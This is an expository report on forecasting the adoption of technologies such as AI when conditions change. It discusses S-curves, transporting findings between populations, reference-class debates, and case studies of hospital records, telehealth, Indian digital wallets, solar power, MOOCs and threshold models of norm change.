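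In the simplest case, the outcome equals a long-run average plus the effects of several other variables, each measured as a deviation from its own average. Leaving out some of these variables makes the forecasts less precise, but they are still right on average because the missing deviations average zero. For the same reason, a change in the strength of the effects doesn't bias the forecasts. But if the long-run average moves, even a forecaster who knew the original equation exactly will keep making errors in the same direction.

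Suppose the share of firms using a technology has risen by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the average then increases to 5. A forecaster who still predicts 2 will be about 3 points too low each year, so a five-year forecast will end up about 15 points too low. A forecaster who instead predicts that each year's gain will equal the previous year's will also be about 3 points too low in the first year, but will be right on average after that.

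The second method adapts quickly, but its forecasts are noisier. If yearly gains vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, its errors have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, because each error combines the random variation of two years. Castle and colleagues compare methods of this kind to insurance, because their forecasts are less accurate in ordinary years but more accurate after a break.

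On an S-curve, the yearly gain in adoption changes even when conditions do not, so a forecaster needs to track a different quantity. If s is the share of the ceiling that adoption has reached, ln(s / (1 − s)) rises by the speed r every year on a logistic curve. A change in speed therefore shifts the average of that yearly rise, while a change in the ceiling shifts the level at which adoption settles. Castle and colleagues show that after a long-run level has moved, models built around it keep producing forecasts that head back towards the old level. A logistic curve with a fixed ceiling has the same weakness.

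### Carrying a finding to a new population

A forecaster can sometimes correct for a difference between past and present adopters. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a causal effect measured in one population applies to another, perhaps after adjustment. They observe that researchers usually list threats to such a generalisation and rarely state the assumptions that would justify it. They aimed to supply those assumptions, which they call "licenses to transport".

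In their main example, researchers in Los Angeles run a trial of a treatment and measure its effect in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the answer is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summed over all values of z.

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means giving everyone treatment x, and z is age. P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York. The formula weights the trial's effect for each age group by the share of New Yorkers in that group.

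The same adjustment works for adoption. Suppose 60% of large firms and 20% of small firms adopted an earlier technology within ten years. If half of all firms were large, overall adoption was 40%. If only a quarter of the firms in a new market are large, the adjusted forecast is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%.

This works only if firm size has the same relationship with adoption as before. In a second example, Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that researchers recorded people's language skills but not their age. Language skills are related to age but don't affect the outcome. No adjustment is needed if language skills differ between the cities only because New Yorkers acquire them younger, but the effect may be different if New Yorkers are older. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so the researchers need to know why language skills differ.

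Firm size could be a stand-in for technical staff. Large firms may have adopted earlier technologies sooner because they employed engineers who could install them. If small firms can now rent a finished service, adjusting for size would correct for an obstacle that no longer exists.

Pearl and Bareinboim also apply their method to one place at two dates, which is closer to forecasting from past data. They describe a medical trial showing that cholesterol predicts heart disease. Drug makers then look for ways to lower cholesterol directly, which changes how the treatment and cholesterol are related. The number of software licences that firms buy might similarly be a good guide to regular use until firms start rewarding managers for buying them.

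Evidence from one population can help with another only if a forecaster has some reason to think the two share a mechanism. The history of electricity is also weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because nobody assigned electric motors to factories at random. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about what caused the past adoption rate before asking whether it carries over.

### Causes, strength and adopters

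A past rate may fail to carry over for any of three reasons. A cause of that rate may have disappeared, as when a firm that rents software has no working machinery to scrap. A cause may still operate but be weaker, as when a trial takes a week instead of a growing season. Or the adopters may be different, as when a rate observed among enthusiasts is used to forecast adoption by people who would rather not change how they work.

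When the strength of a cause changes, the old rate no longer applies, but the relationship between the cause and the rate may still hold. Iowa's rate of adopting hybrid corn would have been a bad forecast for the Southeast, but the relationship between profit and the speed of adoption held in both places. Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with using a curve in which adoption depends only on time. In an appendix to his thesis on hybrid corn, he had explored a model in which profitability directly determined the rate of adoption. A forecaster with a model like that could replace the old profits with current ones. This would be difficult for AI, because the gain from a writing assistant is much harder to measure than extra bushels of corn.

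A steady adoption rate is also weak evidence that the conditions behind it have stayed the same. Cheaper trials may speed up adoption while harder-to-measure benefits slow it by the same amount. If either then changes again, forecasts based on the old rate will become wrong without warning.

### What changes on the curve

A change in conditions can alter the midpoint, speed or ceiling of an S-curve, and each affects a forecast quite differently. In this made-up example, 10% of firms use a technology today, the ceiling is 50%, and the speed is 0.44 a year.

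| Change from today | Part of the curve | Adoption after 5 years | Adoption after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.6% | 47.7% |
| Adoption halts for two years while a regulator decides on approval | Midpoint moves two years later | 24.2% | 44.7% |
| Trials become cheaper and gains easier to see | Speed doubles, which also brings the midpoint forward | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| The technology becomes useful to more kinds of firm | Ceiling rises to 80% | 45.1% | 73.7% |

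The two-year halt lowers adoption by about 10 points after five years but by only 3 after ten. The higher ceiling has a larger effect after ten years than after five. Doubling the speed and raising the ceiling lead to nearly the same adoption after five years, but the results are 24 points apart after ten. So unexpectedly fast growth in the first few years doesn't show whether adoption will reach its old ceiling sooner or go well beyond it.

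Many changes affect more than one part of the curve. A lower price raises the ceiling by making the technology worthwhile for more firms, and it can also increase the speed because each firm gains more. A permanent ban on some uses lowers the ceiling, while a slow approval process mainly delays the midpoint.

### How long the old conditions last

Even if today's conditions match those behind the past rate, they may change before the forecast date. Suppose the chance of such a change is 10% each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The probability that conditions stay the same for n years is then 0.9^n, which is 73% for three years and 35% for ten. The ten-year probability is 60% if the yearly chance of change is 5%, and 11% if it is 20%.

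The 10% is an assumption, and uncertainty about it changes the result. Suppose the yearly chance that the old regime ends is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, averaging 10%. The probability that the regime survives three years is 0.75, about the same as with a fixed 10%. Over ten years it is 0.48 instead of 0.35, because if the yearly chance is really 2%, the regime will probably last the whole decade. A forecaster who uses only the average would underestimate how often old conditions last a long time.

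A break also takes time to affect adoption. If the speed doubles in year nine, adoption in year ten may be only slightly higher than on the old curve. A break is therefore more likely to have happened by a given date than to have made the old forecast badly wrong by then.

When the old regime might break, the forecast may have two peaks, one for each regime. Suppose adoption in ten years will be around 30% of firms if the old regime survives and around 70% if it breaks, with a standard deviation of 8 points in each case. If the old regime has a 35% chance of surviving, the average forecast is 0.35 × 30% + 0.65 × 70%, or 56%. But outcomes close to 56% are only about a fifth as likely as outcomes close to 70%, so anyone who reports only the average is giving a figure that is unlikely under either regime.

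The two peaks merge if each forecast is uncertain enough. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the same example has a single broad peak. Allowing for breaks of different sizes and dates also makes outcomes between the peaks more likely, since a late break would produce one.

### The dispute over the outside view

Psychologists call a forecast based on a class of past cases the outside view, and a forecast based on the details of the present case the inside view. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* summarises the case for the outside view before using it to estimate risks from superhuman AI. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that someone equally good at both methods will usually get a more realistic forecast from the outside view. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner found in *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters typically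 start with a base rate and then adjust it. Without a base rate, a forecaster may start from a number based only on intuition.

The outside view can also support a forecast of rapid change. The economist Robin Hanson has compared advanced AI to the arrival of farming and of industry, each of which was followed by much faster economic growth. On that comparison, another sharp acceleration would be in line with history.

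Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects to people who name a reference class and then treat the discussion as over. He accepts the outside view for closely similar, repeated cases, such as students predicting when they will finish an assignment. The same things tend to delay each assignment, so past delays are a good guide. He does not think the outside view works for something unprecedented, where no past case has the same causes. Critics also complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that supports its view.

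Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should be a starting point for discussion, and that some classes are more plausible than others even when there are many. Comparing them shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. But the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and extinction risk is harder to forecast than how fast firms will adopt AI.

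A common argument for relying on the past is that people who say "this time is different" are usually wrong. This is a fair reason for caution, but if nine out of ten such claims fail, the next one still has a 10% chance of being right. This reference class also mixes claims that are little more than enthusiasm with claims that identify a particular obstacle that has disappeared, and there is no reason to expect both kinds to fail equally often.

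The opposite objection is that reasoning from the past can never foresee anything that happens for the first time. Someone 50,000 years ago who expected life to continue as before would have missed farming, cities and industry, but would have been right about almost every century until then. A forecaster who predicted a revolution every century would have been wrong far more often.

Base rates can also give a probability that AI will spread faster than every technology it is compared with. If AI is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with electricity, computers and the internet, it has a 1 in 4 chance of being the fastest. Against the 31 technologies in the WIPO data, the chance is 1 in 32. Both figures assume no trend in adoption speed, so they are probably too low if newer technologies spread faster. They also don't show how much faster than the others AI would be.

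Freitas-Groff uses a related method for events that have never happened, such as an invention causing human extinction. The method combines an assumption about how likely the event could be with a count of the past occasions on which it did not occur. Under Freitas-Groff's assumption, the estimate after n such occasions is 0.5 / (n + 1), which is 6.25% for seven occasions and 0.6% for 81. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction range from 0.61% to 6.33%, and they depend heavily on the starting assumption and on which inventions count as threatening.

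A forecaster using the outside view can allow for an unprecedented event but cannot tell which technology will bring one. That requires evidence that a particular factor slowed past adoption and that this factor has since changed. For example, AI needs no new factory wiring, which is a reason to expect faster adoption than electricity had, but only to the extent that wiring delayed electricity. Delivering software faster does not shorten the time needed to reorganise production, which was the other part of the delay.

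## When did changed conditions break an adoption trend, and when did they not?

Showing that a change in conditions broke a trend requires estimating how adoption would have gone without the change. This is easiest when the change affected some adopters more than others, as it did with American hospital records and Indian payments. The evidence is weaker for remote medical visits, solar power and online courses, which had no unaffected group to compare with.

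### Electronic records in hospitals

In 2008, 9.4% of American hospitals had electronic health records, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. In February 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which offered hospitals and doctors up to $27 billion for adopting these records and using them in approved ways. By 2015 the share had risen to 83.8%.

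The money came through Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. A hospital could collect payments from each programme for up to four years, starting in 2011 (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014, *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*). Each payment was smaller than the last, and all four added up to two and a half times the first. From October 2014, Medicare also reduced its normal payments to hospitals that had not complied.

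Hospitals' adoption of electronic records was already rising before the HITECH Act, so the increase alone does not show what the act achieved. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha therefore compared 4,268 hospitals that were eligible for the act's payments with 851 that were not, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. Only short-term acute care hospitals were eligible, which left out psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals. The yearly gains below come from the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

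| Hospitals | Average yearly gain, 2008–10 | Average yearly gain, 2011–15 | Increase in yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Not eligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | 3.2 points |

Adoption sped up even among hospitals that received no payments, perhaps because the software had improved. If eligible hospitals would have sped up by the same amount without the payments, then the payments added the remaining 8 or so percentage points a year (Adler-Milstein and Jha estimate 7.9).

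Comparing gains in percentage points can exaggerate a break, because adoption on an S-curve gains more points each year as it approaches the midpoint. Adding 3.2 points a year to the 9.4% of 2008 gives about 16% in 2010. With a ceiling of 100%, that implies a speed of about r = 0.30 a year. Getting from 16% to 83.8% by 2015 takes a speed of about 0.66. So the speed only roughly doubled, even though the yearly gain in points more than quadrupled. At the old speed, adoption would have been about 45% in 2015. This estimate is rough because it takes the old speed from just two years, but it still leaves a large gap to attribute to the act.

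Ineligible hospitals had barely begun to adopt, so they would probably have gained fewer points than eligible hospitals even if nobody had paid either group. Part of the 7.9-point difference may come from their earlier position on the adoption curve.

Dranove and colleagues used another comparison and found a smaller effect. They used each hospital's patients before the act to calculate the payment it could expect, then estimated how that payment affected adoption. They concentrated on independent hospitals, since a parent company may decide for the others. They also defined adoption more loosely, counting a hospital from the year it signed a contract for either of two advanced functions, which let doctors enter orders or write notes electronically.

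By that definition, 48% of independent hospitals had adopted by 2008 and 77% by 2011. Dranove and colleagues estimate that without the act the 2011 figure would have been 67%, and that it would have reached 77% by 2013 anyway. By these estimates, the act caused about a third of the increase and brought adoption forward by two years. Most of the money went to hospitals that would have adopted without it, so each additional adoption cost $48 million, while an advanced system generally cost more than $10 million.

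Both comparisons show that payment sped up adoption, but not whether it also raised the level adoption would eventually reach. Dranove and colleagues give two reasons why hospitals might have held back. One is that a hospital pays for the system while insurers keep much of the saving, in which case some hospitals might never adopt without a subsidy. The other is that hospitals may doubt the benefits and wait for better products, in which case a subsidy mostly changes when they adopt. Their two-year estimate fits the second explanation better.

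Hospitals kept the electronic records after the early payments. Adoption passed 90% within a decade of the act, according to *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*, although small and rural hospitals lagged. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* reports that 98% of hospitals took part in the programme and that it sped up the adoption of basic functions but not advanced ones, including electronic order entry. That is hard to reconcile with the rise in contracts that Dranove and colleagues attribute to the act, though a hospital can sign a contract for a function and make little use of it.

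### Remote medical visits

Until March 2020, Medicare paid for remote visits only for existing patients of certain types of provider, and those patients generally had to live in a rural area or one short of health workers. When the pandemic began, Medicare started paying for remote visits to patients at home anywhere in the country, including new patients, and for some visits by telephone. Remote visits in Medicare rose 63-fold between 2019 and 2020, according to a federal report that TechTarget describes.

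The *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, tracks remote care from 2020 to 2025 in traditional Medicare, where the government pays providers for each service. Among people who received any service that a provider could have delivered remotely, 48% received at least one remotely in 2020. That share fell to 34% in 2021, 29% in 2022, 25% in 2023 and 2024, and 23% in 2025.

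The share of visits held remotely fell much more steeply. *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that remote visits made up more than 40% of Medicare outpatient visits in the first months of the pandemic and later settled at about 5%. Many people still use remote care, but for only a few of their visits. In the first half of 2025, the 4.3 million people who used it averaged 2.6 remote visits each.

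Doctors kept the ability to offer remote visits even as patients used them less. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of doctors whose practices used remote care to manage chronic disease rose from 9.9% in 2018 to 59.2% in 2020, and was still 52.5% in 2024.

The cause of the 2020 jump in remote visits is hard to isolate because Medicare began to pay for them in the same month that patients began to avoid waiting rooms. Congress kept most of the new payment rules in force until September 2025, but use had already fallen by about half from its peak before then. Much of the peak must therefore have come from the pandemic rather than from the payment rules alone.

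A lapse in Medicare's rules on paying for remote visits gave evidence of how payment affects their use. The rules expired on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown. Over the next 17 days, compared with the previous three months, the share of visits that were remote fell by 24% in traditional Medicare and by 13% in Medicare Advantage, the part of the programme that private insurers run. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the decline to clinicians' doubt about whether Medicare would pay them retroactively. PBS's *Medicare patients go without needed treatment as government shutdown disrupts telehealth* reports that Johns Hopkins Medicine carried on at first, then stopped scheduling further remote Medicare visits on 16 October.

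This shows that payment still mattered five years after the rules changed. It probably understates how much payment mattered, because many clinicians expected Congress to restore the rules and pay them later. Congress did restore them, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that the current extension runs until the end of 2027. Repeated short extensions may also have held back investment in remote care, because people respond to how long they expect a policy to last, as Lucas argued.

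The shift to telehealth lasted best where patients seldom need a physical examination. The University of Michigan's *With telehealth coverage on the brink, study shows it hasn’t driven up* puts the remote share in traditional Medicare at 44% for behavioural health, which includes psychiatry and psychotherapy, and at 9% for primary care. Total visits stayed level or fell, so remote visits mostly replaced in-person visits. Healthcare Dive describes a separate dataset in which the remote share of primary care has stayed at around 6 to 7% since 2023.

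Forecasters could have better predicted the use of remote medical visits by separating the visits that patients moved online only to avoid infection from those they had already wanted online but Medicare had refused to pay for. If they had instead fitted an S-curve to the first months of 2020, they would have expected remote visits to keep spreading, and if they had relied on the years before 2020, they would have expected almost none.

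### Electronic payments in India

The pandemic changed medical visits for years, whereas the shock to Indian payments was over in about three months. On 8 November 2016 the Indian government announced that the two highest-value banknotes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86.4% of the value of currency in circulation. People could deposit the old notes in a bank, but the central bank had not printed enough new ones, and it limited withdrawals. Currency in circulation fell by almost half in November. People still had their money, but much of it was in bank accounts, where they could spend it only by cheque, card or other electronic means.

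*Shocks and Technology Adoption* (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023) studies the country's largest digital wallet, a mobile app for paying in shops. Shopkeepers needed only a phone and a bank account to accept payments, and small merchants paid no fees. Before November, its use was growing modestly. In the first week after the announcement, the number of transactions rose by more than 150%, and for the first month it roughly doubled every week.

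Cash was plentiful again by February 2017. The wallet's growth slowed, and transactions dipped briefly early that month, but shops did not go back to their old habits. Mobile wallet use kept growing quickly nationwide until at least the end of 2019.

The national figures cannot show how much of this came from the cash shortage, because the government was promoting electronic payments at the same time. So Crouzet and colleagues compared districts. New notes reached the public through bank branches called currency chests, which had distributed new notes for decades. People waited longer for cash in districts where banks with a currency chest held a small share of deposits.

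In districts one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage by this measure, the value of wallet payments rose by 55% more, and the number of shops using the wallet rose by 20% more. The more exposed districts had not followed a different trend before the shortage. Household spending there fell temporarily, so a local boom cannot explain the increase.

Why should a brief shortage have a lasting effect? Crouzet and colleagues model the choice that each shop faces. Its profit from using cash is M, which depends on how much cash customers have. Its profit from using the wallet is

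E + C·X,

where X is the share of shops already using the wallet, C is the strength of the network effect, and E is the profit from the wallet if no other shop uses it. More shops on the wallet attract more customers to it, which makes it worth more to the next shop.

In one numerical example, M is normally 1, E is 0.97 and C is 0.06. The first shop to join would earn 0.97 instead of 1, so it stays with cash, even though every shop would earn 1.03 if all of them joined. If cash demand then falls to, say, 0.8, the wallet is better even for the first shop, and shops start to switch. Once cash returns, a shop that compares only current profits will keep the wallet if more than half of the others have joined, because at exactly half it earns the same either way (0.97 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 1). If C were zero, the shop would always go back to cash. Shops in the full model also look ahead, so they may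 stay with a smaller network if they expect it to grow.

In the model, users attract users, so new shops should keep joining after the shortage ends. In the more exposed districts, they did so throughout the spring of 2017. This helps to rule out other explanations, such as that shops kept the wallet only because they had already taken the trouble to install it. In that case, the number of users would have stayed high, but new shops would have had little reason to join.

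Network effects should also make the response stronger where many people already used the wallet. Crouzet and colleagues found that the increase in payments was 19% smaller for each additional 50 kilometres between a district and a city with heavy wallet use. They concede that people near such cities may be keener on new technology, but this explanation is less likely because distance did not predict the adoption of mobile phones or online loans.

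Without the network effect, adoption would have been an estimated 45% lower in the medium run, and falling, according to the model fitted to the data. That figure depends on the model, and the district comparison is more direct evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The cash shortage brought new users to wallets, but it had a different effect on debit cards. People who already had cards used them more, with no clear rise in the number of new cards. To accept cards, a shop had to buy a terminal and pay transaction fees, and a few weeks without cash did not remove those costs.

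In the model, a shortage with half the initial loss of cash that lasted twice as long would have raised long-run adoption of the wallet by about 20% and left smaller gaps between districts. After a short shock, places with few users can still have too few for adoption to keep growing on its own.

### Solar power

The price of solar power fell gradually over decades, so conditions didn't change on a single date. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that publishes long-range energy scenarios, repeatedly projected far less solar power than the world later installed. Its scenarios describe what would follow from particular policies, so they are not quite forecasts, but governments and companies often used them that way.

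The agency was not alone. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most models of the energy economy have underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost. The two errors are connected, since a model that overestimates the price of solar panels will also underestimate how many people buy.

Way and colleagues forecast costs from experience curves instead, using methods that they had tested on the past records of more than 50 technologies. The best-known experience curve is Wright's law, which relates the cost of a product to the total amount that manufacturers have ever made:

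cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b).

Here a sets the starting cost and b sets how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by the same percentage. If each doubling lowers it by 20%, b is about 0.32, and ten doublings reduce the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its original level.

The formula does not include time. Ten doublings of production take 20 years if production doubles every two years, and 40 years if it doubles every four. Way and colleagues therefore forecast the probable cost of solar power for a given amount of deployment. They did not predict how much the world would deploy, but worked through three scenarios for it.

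So the relationship between production and cost was a better guide than projections that assumed slower progress, but it cannot replace a forecast of adoption. A forecaster still has to estimate how many more people will buy at the lower price and how quickly. Those purchases add to cumulative production and reduce the price further, so an early error in either the cost or the adoption forecast will carry over to the other.

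It is also hard to show that production causes the fall in cost. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law makes cost proportional to exp(−b·g·t). Cost would follow the same curve if it fell by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production. The two explanations fit the past equally well, and their predictions differ only when the growth rate of production changes. Governments also subsidised solar power, which raised installations directly as well as through lower costs.

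The growth trend in solar power did not break. The projections failed because they assumed that growth would soon slow down. In a related working paper, Farmer, Ives and colleagues describe a slow transition away from fossil fuels as one in which deployment grows more slowly than it does now. A forecaster who expects growth to slow is also predicting a break in the trend, and needs a reason for it.

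But falling costs did change the conditions of adoption. When solar power was expensive, it was worth using only in a few cases, such as on satellites and in places far from the grid. As it became cheaper, it could compete with other sources of electricity in more of the world, which raised the ceiling on adoption.

### Massive open online courses

A massive open online course, or MOOC, is a university course that anyone can take over the internet. MOOCs first attracted wide attention in 2012. They were free, they had no entrance requirements, and students could start them from home within minutes, so they seemed to remove several obstacles to higher education. Advocates expected them to transform higher education and reach people who could not afford a university or get to one.

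*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined six years of data from courses that Harvard and MIT ran on the edX platform. Between October 2012 and May 2018, more than 5.6 million people made nearly 13 million registrations for 261 courses. More than half of those who registered for a course never opened it. The share of learners who came back in their second year fell from 38% for the first group to 7% by 2016–17. These figures are from Times Higher Education's *Online university courses for the masses fail to materialise*.

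EdSurge's *Article in Journal Science Argues MOOC Participation Is Declining as Providers Pivot* (2019) reports that nearly all the growth in MOOC participation came from the world's richest countries and that the low completion rates did not improve. Activity peaked in 2016, according to the education blog e-Literate.

Registrations were a poor measure of adoption because registering was free. Completion may be too strict a measure, since some people register only to watch a few lectures, but that would not explain why fewer and fewer learners returned. The study covers only two universities' courses and has no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have made more people stay.

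Many MOOC providers later closed off part of their free material and began to run paid online programmes for universities. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente concluded that MOOCs may be most useful as a route to online professional degrees, according to Harvard Magazine's *Will future online education become limited to professional degrees?* (2019). *Meet Me in the Middle* (Joyner, 2022) studies Georgia Institute of Technology degrees of this kind, which combine the scale and flexibility of a MOOC with an accredited qualification.

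So the universities kept the technology and attached it to the product it was supposed to replace. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, quoted on Picciano's blog, write that new education technologies are usually "domesticated by existing cultures and systems".

MOOCs made lectures cheap and easy to access, but a degree also gives students a qualification employers recognise, deadlines, teachers who notice when they fall behind, and classmates to work with. People without access to a university often lacked these things too. People who already had a degree needed them less, and MOOCs mainly served people who were already educated.

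### What separates the five cases

A change in conditions broke a trend when it affected the factor that was limiting adoption at the time.

| Case | What mainly limited adoption | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | The cost to the hospital, compared with its own share of the benefit | The government paid hospitals to adopt | Faster adoption, though perhaps by only a few years; advanced use lagged |
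| Remote medical visits | Medicare's refusal to pay, and the preference for visits in person | Medicare began to pay under temporary rules that Congress kept extending; fear of infection changed preferences for a while | A very large jump, then a fall to a level well above the old one |
| Digital wallets in India | Too few other users | A cash shortage made many shops join at once | A lasting increase, strongest near places with many users |
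| Solar power | Its cost compared with other sources of power | Costs kept falling as production grew | Growth continued long after projections had it slowing down |
| Online courses | The lack of a recognised qualification and of support for students | Lectures became free and available anywhere | Many registrations, but degrees kept their place |

The size of a break also depends on what limits adoption next. Suppose suitable software exists for 80% of hospitals, 15% can justify the cost, and 60% have staff who can run it. If the hospitals that clear the hardest obstacle also clear the easier ones, adoption can't exceed 15%. Software that suits every hospital would not change that limit. A subsidy that made the cost worthwhile for 95% of hospitals would raise it to 60%, the share with staff who can run the software.

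The rule is less strict if the obstacles are unrelated to one another, because every improvement then helps somewhat. The ceiling in this example would be 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.60, or about 7%. Better software would raise it to 9% and the subsidy would raise it to about 46%, so relaxing the tightest limit still helps far more than anything else.

Remote visits had a second limit of this kind. Even after Medicare paid for them, their use depended on whether the patient needed to be in the room. That was less often necessary for psychotherapy than for primary care, so the same change in payment rules led to a large and lasting shift in psychotherapy and a small one in primary care.

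These five cases are well known partly because their results were striking, so they cannot show how often a change in conditions breaks a trend. It is also easy to pick a limiting factor that fits a known result, but a forecaster has to identify that factor beforehand.

Such evidence existed in some of these cases. Medicare's written rules showed that most patients had no coverage for remote visits. Before the HITECH Act, hospitals in large systems had adopted electronic records more often than independent ones, which suggested that a lack of money or expertise was holding the others back. And e-Literate had documented by 2013 that MOOC students dropped out in large numbers within the first two or three weeks. Those students already had free access to the lectures, so something other than access was stopping them.

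## Are regularities about social change more reliable?

Many forecasts of AI deployment also rely on claims about society, for example that norms change slowly, that people get used to new things, and that nobody refuses a profitable technology for long. Each of these claims is often true, but none is reliable enough to support a forecast on its own.

Norms can stay the same for decades and then change within a few years or even weeks. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives the examples of smoking in public, same-sex marriage, and handshaking, an age-old custom that suddenly became inappropriate when COVID-19 spread. It notes that people may share a reason to change but not act on it, because the first to break a norm often suffer for it. So whether a norm changes depends on what people expect of each other as well as what they want.

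### How similar populations end up far apart

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of other people who must do something before that person will do it too. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

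If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join just one person, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51.

For any crowd, the share who have joined follows the rule

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

where r(t) is the share who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r. Suppose thresholds in a very large crowd follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. If their standard deviation is 12 points, the rule gives a final share of about 4%. If it is 13 points, everyone joins. No ordinary opinion survey could tell these two crowds apart.

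Granovetter suggested that the model could be applied to the spread of innovations. His example was women in Korean villages, who might wait to use birth control until enough of their neighbours did. If adoption works like this, two nearly identical populations can respond to a technology in opposite ways. A historical frequency could then be accurate across many populations but of little use for predicting what a particular one will do.

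Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that this fragility depends partly on the unrealistic assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. They simulated groups of 100 drawn from a population with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, close to the tipping point in the example above. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. When each person had a small chance of acting too early or too late, the groups reached full participation within about 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 did so within 10 steps, but groups of 10 people remained very unpredictable.

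Randomness had the opposite effect in populations with too few people willing to go first. These populations would reliably have stayed inactive under exact thresholds, but with randomness, someone occasionally acted by chance and led the rest to act.

The lack of one person is therefore less likely to stall change in a whole country than in Granovetter's crowd. But small groups, such as hospital boards and the partners of a law firm, make many of the decisions about AI at work. Granovetter also pointed out that people may see only what those near them are doing, in which case a large population can behave like many small ones.

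### Concealed preferences

Forecasters could still predict social change if they could measure thresholds, but people have reasons to hide them. The economist Timur Kuran developed this idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, the CIA judged in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men of his age would not live to see Russia's revolution.

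In Kuran's model, people weigh the social rewards of siding with the majority against the discomfort of misrepresenting what they think. In a simplified version, let x, between 0 and 1, be how strongly someone privately favours change, and let S be the share of people they expect to support it in public. Supporting change is worth S + x to them, and supporting the status quo is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). They publicly support change when S + x is greater than 1, so someone with x = 0.8 has a threshold of 20% and waits until they expect more than that share of people to support it too.

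If everyone has x = 0.8 and expects no one else to speak up, everyone publicly supports a status quo they all dislike. If an event then persuades them that 21% will speak up, every public opinion changes at once, even though no private opinion has changed. Afterwards people talk openly about their old grievances, which makes the change look inevitable.

The theory is easier to apply to past surprises than to future ones, because someone can attribute almost any surprise to hidden preferences afterward. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran also counts Brexit and Donald Trump's victory over Hillary Clinton as surprises of this kind. These are weaker examples, since British voters chose Brexit by only 52% to 48%, so an ordinary polling error could explain why forecasters got it wrong.

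Workers could hide either doubts about AI or support for it. They may keep their doubts to themselves in an office where managers promote AI, and they may use it without telling anyone in an office where colleagues regard it as cheating. Visible use would overstate support in the first office and understate it in the second.

### The critical-mass experiment

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can control how many people push for a change. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, and both partners typed a name for the same pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Participants did not know how large their group was and saw only their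 own and their partner's choices.

Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added people who worked for them and always used a different name. The size of this committed minority varied between groups.

| Committed minority | Groups | Other members using the new name at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% (at most 21%) | 5 | 6% on average |
| 25% to 31% | 5 | 72% to 100% |

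In one matched pair of groups, a single extra committed person made the difference between failure and success.

The result supports the idea of a tipping point, but Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a universal figure. In their model, the tipping point depends partly on how many past meetings people take into account when they choose. Earlier studies had suggested figures from 10% to 40%. The participants also had no attachment to the name they were using, and they lost money whenever they failed to match. People usually get some benefit from using an AI system whatever others do, so the experiment is more relevant to shared rules, such as whether a school accepts essays written with AI, than to private use.

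Threshold models can predict norm change well in the laboratory. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) gradually changed what participants preferred. In 96% of their experimental societies, a threshold model correctly predicted whether norms would change. When participants could set the penalty for breaking the norm, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the same researchers explain that no one had been able to use data from outside the laboratory to identify which models can predict tipping.

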